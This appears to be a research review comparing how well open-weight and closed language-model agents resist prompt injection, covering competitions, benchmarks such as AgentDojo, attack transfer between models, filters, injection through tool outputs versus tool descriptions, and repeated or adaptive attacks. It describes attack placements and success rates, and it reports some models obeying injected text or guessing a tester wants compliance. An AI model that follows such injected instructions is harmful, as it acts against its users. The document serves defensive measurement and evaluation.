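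Models trained to rank a few fixed roles may not generalise to finer distinctions either. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks with up to 12 levels of authority, marked by numbers in the prompt. The conflicts were simple, such as two incompatible rules for formatting code, and none involved an attack. Even leading models passed only about 40% of the tasks, and changing how the prompt expressed the levels lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

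A model passed a task only if it followed every winning instruction. A coding task had six of them on average, so a model that followed each one 86% of the time would pass only about 40% of such tasks if its errors were independent. But accuracy also fell as the number of levels grew, and in the coding tasks Zhang and colleagues could add levels without increasing the number of instructions the model had to follow. Keeping track of the ranking was therefore difficult in itself, even though the prompt spelled it out.

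## Are closed models more robust because they are closed?

In most comparisons, the models that best resist injected text are closed, but keeping the weights private probably explains little of their advantage. Some closed models are among the easiest to hijack, and several recent open-weight models resist standard attacks almost completely. Differences in training would better explain these results, but developers publish too little about their training to confirm this.

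### What comes with a closed model

A closed model often differs from an open-weight one in its size, its training against injection, the filters in its service, and whether attackers can access its weights. Only the last difference follows directly from keeping the weights private.

Many studies vary several of these factors at once. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) hid injected text in scientific papers and asked 13 models to score the papers from 0 to 35. One kind of attack raised the average score by 13.95 points for Mistral-Small and 12.59 for Gemma-3-27B, both open-weight models. Scores from the closed models rose much less. For example, an attack that raised GPT-5-mini's scores by 1.84 points raised GPT-5's by 0.34.

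But the eight open-weight models had only 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the five closed ones included some of the leading models of the time. The open-weight models also reviewed 200 papers, 15% of which were conference templates with no scientific content, while the closed models reviewed a different set of 50, 30% of which were templates. One of the small open-weight models, Qwen3-30B, resisted about as well as GPT-5-mini, with average changes mostly between −0.82 and +2.25 points.

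Bazinska and colleagues found that closed models generally did better than open-weight ones on b3, the benchmark built from attacks that people wrote in a game. They caution that closed services typically include extra safeguards, so the benchmark compares whole systems with bare models. The gap was also modest. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a vulnerability score of 0.34, better than that of GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

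The choice of attacks may even have made the closed models look less robust. Bazinska and colleagues kept the attacks that did best on average against seven models, at least six of them closed. The selection would have had this effect if attacks work best on models similar to those they were developed on.

### A competition with the filters off

A three-week public competition removed two of the four differences. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with AI developers and government institutes. The organisers asked developers to switch off any filters in their services, and participants reached every model through the same website, so they could not use the open models' weights. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

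Of the competition's 41 scenarios, 18 used agents that call tools, 15 used coding agents and 8 used agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Each scenario started partway through a conversation. The participant wrote the text for one place that an outsider could control, such as an email or a code comment, and the agent then had one turn to respond. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers usually know less, so the organisers treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

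In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the agent's final answer. Each participant saw the models under random names, which made it harder to pick a target by reputation.

The most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the least robust, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were both closed. Their attack success rates (ASRs) were 0.5% and 8.5%. At least one attack succeeded even against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which excluded four scenarios from a pilot round.

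Four of the 13 models had open weights: Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-VL-235B and SecAlign-70B. As a group, they were less robust than the Claude and GPT models. But attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 Thinking only 4.8% of the time, a little over half the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so here an open-weight model was more robust than a closed model of similar ability.

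The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the open-weight models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, cannot process images, so their scores exclude the computer-use scenarios. Gemini's ASR was 16.2% in those scenarios and 8.9% in the tool-use ones. Without the computer-use scenarios, it would still have had the highest ASR, but by a much smaller margin.

Capability explained little of the variation in ASR. Across the 13 models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond score and ASR was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly more robust. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 30% of the time (*p* = 0.3).

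Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist injected instructions. The organisers kept 217 successful attacks on it for later tests, with at most nine from any one scenario, so participants must have successfully attacked it in at least 25 scenarios. Training against injection evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will resist skilled attackers who can keep trying.

The closed group did well largely because of two developers. Three of its nine models were Anthropic's and two were OpenAI's. The other four came from Google, xAI and Amazon, and their results varied widely. The closed group's greater robustness could therefore be mainly due to Anthropic and OpenAI training their models well.

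The requirement to hide the attack also widened the differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the judge of its final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and when Claude Opus 4.5 did so, its answer passed 24% of the time. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 by the headline figures, but between 5 and 16 times as vulnerable if we count harmful actions alone.

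Participants chose their own targets, so effort was uneven, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Still, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, so its models' strong results warrant some caution, though the random names make it unlikely that participants deliberately favoured them.

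### Attacks that work on other models

Private weights would offer less protection if attackers could develop an attack on an open-weight model and then use it on a closed one. The organisers tested how well attacks carry over by rerunning 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models, plus Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. Models without image support faced 2,449 of them. These are some of the results:

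| Model | Weights | Share of attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier (Amazon) | closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | open | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 2.5% |

The rates are far higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once. Open and closed models are mixed in the upper part of the table, and the most susceptible closed model had almost the same rate as the most susceptible open one.

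Attacks that had beaten robust models also worked on many other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Claude Opus 4.5, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time.

The reverse was rare. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3-VL-235B worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5.

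The organisers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable ones rely on simpler tricks. A plainer explanation is that only the strongest attacks beat robust models, and those attacks would also do well on other models even if every model had the same kind of weakness. Participants could also adapt a successful attack for use on another model, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

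A closed model's protection seems to depend on how robust it is. The organisers kept 276 attacks on Qwen3-VL-235B and published 95 that had beaten it but failed against every closed model. If those 95 are all the ones that failed to carry over, about two thirds of the 276 worked on at least one closed model. Attackers could therefore use an open-weight model to prepare attacks on a weak closed one, but they would succeed much less often against Claude Opus 4.5.

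Attacks that beat more robust models tended to carry over better to other models, so as open-weight models become more robust, they might become more useful practice targets than the four in the competition. People wrote these attacks by hand, and attacks that a program optimises using a model's weights may carry over differently.

None of these comparisons between open and closed models gave attackers the weights, so access to weights cannot explain the gaps in robustness. In practice, though, open-weight models may be more exposed than these results suggest, because an attacker could use the weights.

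### Large open-weight models

Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment project, tried to separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its being open or closed, in an experiment described on a web forum. The open-weight models in the first round had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the closed ones were all presumably much larger, so Fisher added 16 open-weight models with 31 to 675 billion parameters. The experiment covered 42 models and about 5,000 trials in total.

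Larger open-weight models were not consistently more robust. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, followed the injected text in 80 of 90 trials, while Gemma-3-4B resisted it in all 90 and still answered the user's questions. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each failed in 80 of 90 trials. But in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, the failure rate fell from 94% for the 30B model to 83% for the 120B model and 34% for the largest.

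The design supports at most a tentative conclusion, because each model had only six trials per type of injection. A model that obeys 39% of the time would resist in all six trials about one time in 20. Gemma-3-4B had a perfect record here but followed a direct order in 61% of cases in the search-ranking experiments, so its record doesn't show that it resists injections in general.

In many of the trials, the injected text asked for an odd string that a model could recognise as part of a test. Qwen3.5-397B identified the injection in 62 of 86 trials but obeyed it in 39 of those. In its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that the tester wanted it to comply. The result of such a trial depends on the model's guess about the test as well as its preference for the user. Fisher also found four mistakes in the scoring and design, and corrected them by rescoring the saved responses.

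Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a larger and more controlled comparison of open-weight models. Reflection AI tested its own open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion for each token, alongside ten others. The tests used versions of two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, that the company had adapted to its own agent software. Every attack placed the same message, written as though it came from the user, in a tool's output.

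| Model | ASR, AgentDojo version | Same, with a warning in the prompt | ASR, AgentDyn version | Utility without an attack, AgentDojo version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 93.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 91.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 60.8% |
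| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 89.7% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 85.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 75.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 83.5% |

Models with open weights can strongly resist this attack. Four of the models had an attack success rate below 1% on both benchmarks while completing more than 90% of the users' tasks on the first benchmark. Others followed the injected text in a third or more of cases. Whether a model is open or closed cannot explain this spread, since all 11 models have open weights.

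Reflection AI warns that the scores are not comparable with published AgentDojo and AgentDyn results, because its software runs the agents differently. Nemotron 3 Ultra completes relatively few tasks even when there is no attack, so its low ASR is partly due to inaction. Most importantly, the attack never changed, so the results don't show how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts the injected text to each one. Developers could also have trained on similar attacks, because AgentDojo has been public since 2024.

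Beam's results against a more persistent attacker were less reassuring. Gray Swan tested it with a program that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios the program found one that did. That result covers several kinds of attack, including injection. Gray Swan had trained the program against Claude models, so Reflection AI advises caution in comparing Beam's result with those of other models.

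### Filters and hidden instructions

The short warning in Reflection AI's prompt told the agent to treat tool outputs as data, ignore any instructions in them and continue with the user's task. It cut Inkling 1T's ASR on the AgentDojo version from 43.4% to 1.1% without reducing the model's utility when there was no attack.

If a closed service added a similar warning that outsiders could not see, its model might look far more robust than an open-weight model tested without one. The difference would come from a paragraph that anyone could add to either model. But warnings do not always work so well. In Fisher's trials, a one-line instruction to treat tool outputs as data did not reduce compliance, and a longer policy reduced it only to about half.

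A filter can also change a model's apparent robustness. Dhouib and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta that reads each tool output before the agent does. When it detects an injection, the agent receives a short notice in place of the whole output. These are the results on AgentDojo for two open-weight models:

| Model | ASR | ASR with filter | Utility under attack | Utility under attack with filter |
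|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 39.5% | 16.1% | 64.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8% | 2.7% | 80.0% | 58.6% |

The filter more than halved the ASR in both cases, but it also removed information that the agents needed for the user's task. A hidden filter like this could therefore give a closed service a low ASR, though the loss of utility would hint at the filter. A filter that removed only the injected text would be harder to detect.

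Filters may explain part of the closed models' lead on b3. They are unlikely to explain the differences in the Gray Swan competition if the developers switched them off as asked.

### Exceptions in both directions

Qwen3.8-27B had an ASR of only 5.8% on AgentDojo, even though the researchers had given it no additional training against injection and no filter. Its ASR on AgentDyn was 4.2%, compared with 53.4% for Gemma-4-12B. Qwen3.8-27B completed 88.7% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack, so its low ASR wasn't due to an inability to do the tasks. These results come only from fixed attacks, so they don't show that it would resist human attackers as well as Claude Opus 4.5 did.

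The other open-weight models in the same study ranked differently on different benchmarks. Gemma-4-12B was much more susceptible than Nemotron-3-Nano on AgentDojo, but on the standard version of InjecAgent, a set of simulated tool calls, its attack success rate was 1.0%, compared with 26.7% for Nemotron-3-Nano. A closed model could therefore seem more or less robust than open-weight models in general, depending on which of these two models it was compared with.

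Comparing open and closed models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training, but the results are inconsistent. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested xAI's Grok-2, which has open weights, and its closed successor, Grok-3. On InjecAgent, ordinary injections worked 16.4% of the time on Grok-2 and 2.3% of the time on Grok-3. But Grok-3 was more vulnerable to attacks that imitated the format of a chat. Across the six variants tested on both models, the average attack success rate was 8.0% for Grok-2 and 15.0% for Grok-3. On AgentDojo, the averages were 5.3% for Grok-2 and 23.7% for Grok-3.

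OpenAI's models also give mixed results. Chang and colleagues found that ordinary injections on AgentDojo worked 0.3% of the time on the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 6.4% of the time on the closed GPT-4o. But gpt-oss-120b often made needless tool calls and stopped early when it encountered an injection. It completed 66.7% of user tasks without an attack and 19.6% under these attacks, so its resistance to injections did little to protect the user's task. On b3, with reasoning turned on, gpt-oss-120b was more vulnerable than even GPT-5 nano.

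The models in these pairs also differ in age, size and purpose. A cleaner test would compare a bare copy of one open-weight model with the same model accessed through its developer's service. The size and training would be identical, so any difference in ASR would have to come from the service. To measure the effect of access to weights, researchers could attack the bare copy with and without using its gradients.

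### Why jailbreak studies do not answer the question

Many studies compare how well open and closed models refuse harmful requests, including requests that users disguise in a jailbreak. Their results are weak evidence of how well the models resist injection.

Reflection AI measured both abilities in the same models. For refusals, it used conversations that people had written about 15 kinds of harm, and about half of these tried to get around the model's safeguards. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that each model refused or redirected, next to its ASR in the AgentDojo version:

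| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected | ASR for injection |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.1% | 32.5% |
| Inkling 1T | 79.1% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.8% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8% | 0.9% |

GPT-OSS-120B refused far more harmful requests than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it was also far more likely to follow injected text.

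Someone who wants harmful help from an open-weight model can jailbreak it by retraining a private copy to stop refusing. An attacker who plants text on a web page can study the same weights to find better attacks, but can't retrain the copy that the victim uses, and the victim wants to keep that copy's defences in place. Evidence that people can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals therefore doesn't show that the model is equally easy to hijack through a web page.

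### The case for training

Size, filters and access to weights do not explain the differences between models in the Gray Swan competition, so training is the most plausible explanation. The competition's organisers reached a similar conclusion, although they had no direct measure of how each developer had trained its models.

Comparing versions of the same model supports this view, because the developer and the form of release stay the same. On Reflection AI's version of AgentDojo, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the injected text in 17.9% of cases, and its open-weight successor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never did. In the competition's transfer test, the attack success rate fell from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, both closed models. New versions usually differ in more than their training against injection, so general improvements may also have contributed.

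Developers of closed models may have an advantage in this training. After the competition, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models. The public received only the 95 attacks that had failed on every closed model, so developers outside the competition have less access to the most useful examples. With the same data, they could presumably train an open-weight model just as well.

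## When can the robustness scores of two models be compared?

Two models' robustness scores are comparable if the same attacks reached both models by the same route, with the same limits on each run and the same safeguards. Published scores rarely meet all these conditions, and changing just one can reverse a ranking.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) showed this for the injection surface, the place where injected text enters. They tested 13 models on AgentDojo's four task suites: banking, travel, office chat and general office work. In every test, the agent had one tool that the attacker controlled.

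In one condition, the injected text came at the end of the tool's output, as in most benchmarks. In the other, exactly the same text came at the end of the tool's description, which the model reads before it decides which tool to call. The user's task, the attacker's goal, the agent software and the check for success stayed the same. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) for seven of the models, averaged over the four suites:

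| Model | Text in the tool's output | Text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |

Of the 78 possible pairs of the thirteen models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the injected text moved from the tool output to the tool description. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so the ranking for outputs was almost useless for predicting the ranking for descriptions. The average attack success rate was 31.5% for descriptions and 37.5% for outputs, so descriptions were not more dangerous in general.

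For most models, testing tool outputs alone would have missed little. The higher of a model's two attack success rates (ASRs) exceeded its ASR for outputs by a median of only 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1 points, mainly because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. These were also the only two models with an ASR below 10% for outputs, so anyone who used the usual test, which covers only outputs, to choose the most robust model would have picked one of the two for which that test was most misleading.

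Sakib and colleagues did not test why models differ in this way. One possible reason is that developers train their models to distrust tool outputs more than tool descriptions, which normally come from the application's developer and contain legitimate directions for using the tool. GPT-5.4's results would fit that explanation, as well as the TRACER experiments, in which resistance learned in one wrapper only partly carried over to others.

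The researchers then tried to predict each model's weaker surface. They set aside one suite at a time, found which surface had the higher ASR on the other three, and predicted the same for the fourth. The prediction was right in 40 of the 52 cases (76.9%). Always predicting tool outputs would have been right in 31 cases, or 34 if ties count as correct, so a model's record on the other suites helped only modestly.

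Testing each model on its predicted surface gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for testing outputs alone and 46.5% for testing whichever surface had the higher ASR. The 6.6-point gain over outputs alone has a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−1.5 to 18.2). Predicting the surface from other developers' models did worse than testing outputs alone. It takes less work to try both surfaces on a few tasks first, and choosing the surface after five paired trials gave an average ASR of 44.1%.

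The main experiment used only one template for the injected text, and another might produce a different ranking. Some models were also tested on far fewer cases (25 in the office-chat suite instead of 105), so some pairs of models can't be compared on the same full set of tasks. In a small replication with four new scenarios, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 kept their opposite weaknesses, but Llama-3.3-70B switched from being weaker on outputs to weaker on descriptions. The general finding that the surface matters therefore looks more secure than any one model's profile.

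A defence can also work on one surface and fail on the other. In a test with three models on the banking suite, repeating the user's request in the prompt lowered the ASR for outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the ASR for descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld tools from the agent stopped every attack on both surfaces, but the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

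### Cost limits, judges and agent software

Even when every model faces the same attacks, the conditions of each run can affect the score. *INFUSE* combines 40 tasks with 56 attacks to test agents that issue commands one at a time in a computer's terminal. Its 41,824 attack runs cover 19 models. In the 26,220 runs without defences, the ASR ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

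The 3.2% is misleading because a spending limit cut many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs short, perhaps before the agent had reached the injected text. Each task allowed between $1 and $3 per run, which buys fewer steps from an expensive model than from a cheap one, so two models given the same budget are not necessarily tested equally.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rank also depends on how attack success is judged. The 3.2% ASR comes from a language model, GPT-4o mini, that read a record of each run, and it is the lowest of the 19 models. A program that checked for concrete traces, such as a changed file, found a rate of 11.4%, which is only the seventh lowest.

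Both methods make mistakes. In one sample, for instance, the judge, GPT-4o mini, missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human labellers thought the agent had followed the injected text. That sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge's error rate over all runs was probably lower.

General ability explained little of the variation in ASR between models. The correlation between ASR and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. More able models were only slightly more robust on average.

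The length of a model's runs was a better predictor. Models that took more steps on the tasks when there was no attack tended to have a higher ASR, with a correlation of about 0.50. Within each model, however, the correlation between run length and attack success was about zero, which suggests that the main reason is not that longer runs give the injected text more chances to work. Models that take more steps may share some other trait, such as a habit of exploring more files or treating whatever they find there as part of the task.

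Robustness scores also depend on the agent software, or harness. *INFUSE* took 456 successful attacks and repeated them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model, task and attack. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the drop could be chance, because a rerun of cases chosen for their success will usually include some failures. The experiment also left out attacks that had failed in the original harness, some of which might have worked in the new ones, so it doesn't give the overall ASR in either tool.

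### One attempt or many

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, gives attack success rates for single and repeated attempts. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition and that worked on many of the models they targeted. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% against Claude Opus 5. With 15 attempts, at least one succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic measured all of these rates, including those for OpenAI's model.

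For GPT-5.6 Sol, independent attempts would have given 1 − 0.969<sup>15</sup>, or about 38%, nearly twice the reported rate. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If scenario *s* has its own success probability *p<sub>s</sub>* and there are *S* scenarios, the average becomes

$$P_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left[1-(1-p_s)^k\right]$$

Suppose that attacks succeeded 14% of the time in 22% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt would be 3.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 19.7%, very close to the reported figures. Other patterns could also fit. For example, attempts that resemble one another would have a similar effect, because if one fails, the next is also likely to fail.

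Earlier Claude models show the same pattern over more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. In the table, the last column shows what independent attempts would give:

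| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |

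The rows come from at least three different tests, so they can be used to compare one attempt with many, but not to rank all of the models. Results can depend heavily on the setting. For example, none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment.

The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. For example, injected text might succeed against model A in 5% of attempts in every scenario, and against model B in 50% of attempts in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the others. Model A looks safer after one attempt, with an average success rate of 5% against 10%. But over 15 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 54% for model A and 20% for model B.

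When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in a graphical interface, with 200 attack attempts in each of 14 scenarios, whether reasoning made the model more robust depended on the measure. With reasoning on, 7.14% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 7 of the scenarios. With reasoning off, 6.21% of attempts succeeded, but they were spread over 9 scenarios. The share of successful attempts matters more for an attacker who plants a text once, while the share of scenarios with any success matters more for one who can return to the same agent. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also make a real attacker easier to detect.

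Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, which is newer than Claude Opus 5, as its most robust model to date on the same benchmark. But in those tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer when a filter blocks a request, so the results are for a system that can use two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company released the next versions in November.

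### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Like the attack in Reflection AI's tests, the 1,130 attacks in Anthropic's comparison are fixed, so Anthropic also tested its models against adaptive attackers. For coding and computer use, it used Shade, Gray Swan's program for finding attacks. For agents that browse the web, it used attacks by professional red-teamers. The table gives results with reasoning turned on and no added safeguards. The first column is the chance of a success within 15 attempts, and the others are shares of single attempts:

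| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive, coding | Adaptive, computer use | Adaptive, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the least robust of the four models against the fixed attacks but the most robust in two of the three adaptive tests. Claude Mythos 5 was nearly as robust as Claude Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark but about eight times as vulnerable when browsing. The tests also differ in their tasks and in how the injected text reaches the model, so the adaptive attackers may not be the only reason the results differ.

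OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models also ranked in the opposite order on two sets of tests. On Anthropic's fixed benchmark, the chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. For OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

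OpenAI's figure for Sol is close to the 3.1% that Anthropic measured for single attempts. This is probably a coincidence, because the most robust of the three models in one company's tests was the least robust in the other's. The differences in OpenAI's tests are small and could partly be noise, but they don't include the large gap between Sol and Luna that Anthropic found.

The choice of models used to develop the attacks can also bias a comparison. Suppose that 5% of all attacks succeed against each of two models, but only half of the attacks that succeed against the first also succeed against the second. A benchmark made only of attacks that succeed against the first model would give it an ASR near 100% and the second an ASR near 50%, although the two are equally robust. Anthropic warns that its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable because that model was a target in the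 competition that supplied the attacks.

The same problem arises when someone trains an automated attacker against one developer's models. The attacker may learn weaknesses particular to those models, which would make other developers' models look safer. If the developer then trains its next model on the attacks, the bias can favour that model instead, because it was trained on this attacker's attacks and competing models were not. Beam's score comes from a Gray Swan attacker trained against Claude models, so Reflection AI's caution about the score is reasonable whichever way the bias runs.

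This could also affect comparisons between old and new models. For the coding test, Gray Swan optimised Shade against an earlier set of models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones. If that set included Claude Opus 4.8, part of the fall from its 7.03% to Claude Opus 5's 0.56% could be because the attacker was better suited to the older model. That probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since the fall was just as large in the computer-use test, where the attacker could optimise directly against the test cases.

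### What a fair comparison should report

A low ASR means little without utility figures, as the invented models A and B showed. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano both had an ASR of 8.4%, but under attack Claude Haiku 4.5's utility fell from 75.0% to 52.6%, while GPT-5 nano's fell only from 65.0% to 63.3%. GPT-5 completed 94.3% of user tasks under attack despite an ASR of 26.3%, often by following the injected text as well as doing the user's task. Utility under attack can therefore be high even when security is poor, so readers need both figures.

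The reasoning setting needs to be stated for each test, because its effect can vary between tests even for the same model. Turning reasoning on lowered the ASR for Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browsing test. Comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't could therefore favour either model.

Safeguards around a model can affect its score more than the choice of model does. When Anthropic added a filter on incoming text and another on the agent's actions in the browsing test, Claude Opus 4.8's attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. That drop is larger than the gap between any two of the models tested without safeguards. A fair comparison either removes such filters from both models or is labeled as a comparison of complete services.

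The uncertainty in a score depends on the number of scenarios as well as the number of attempts. In the computer-use test, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, all in one scenario. The 0.54% success rate is therefore less precise than 2,800 attempts would suggest. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 14 scenarios, and a 95% confidence interval for that share runs from less than 1% to about 34%. Uneven sample sizes cause a similar problem in *INFUSE*, where the ASR of 20.2% for Gemini 3 Flash comes from only 94 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the interval would be about 13% to 29%, which includes the scores of more than a third of the other models.

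At a minimum, then, a comparison should report the injection surfaces, the attacker and number of attempts, utility with and without an attack, the reasoning setting, any filters, the harness, the budget for each run, and the uncertainty. This is how Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol measures up:

| Condition | What the system card reports |
|---|---|
| Surfaces | Coding, computer use and tool use, combined into one rate |
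| Attacker and attempts | Fixed attacks that worked on many models; rates for 1 and 15 attempts |
| Utility | Not given for this test |
| Reasoning setting | On for all models |
| Filters | None added for Claude; unknown for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Harness | Not described for this test |
| Budget | Number of attempts, but no limit on steps or spending |
| Uncertainty | No margin of error stated with the rates |

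The missing information on filters probably doesn't invalidate the result, because any filter in OpenAI's service would be more likely to lower GPT-5.6 Sol's ASR than to raise it. The gap between the models without filters could be even larger. The missing utility figures are a bigger problem, because they would show whether Claude Opus 5 finished the user's work or stopped when it encountered an injection. Anthropic also says its browsing environments never appeared in training, but doesn't say the same about this benchmark.

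The comparison is still good evidence that Claude Opus 5 resists these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, since the rates within 15 attempts differ tenfold. It is much weaker evidence that Claude Opus 5 is ten times as robust in general, given how much the scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and the GPT-5.6 models changed when the test changed. A stronger comparison would run both models without filters in the same harness, give an attacker the same number of attempts to adapt to each model, and count the user tasks each completed.
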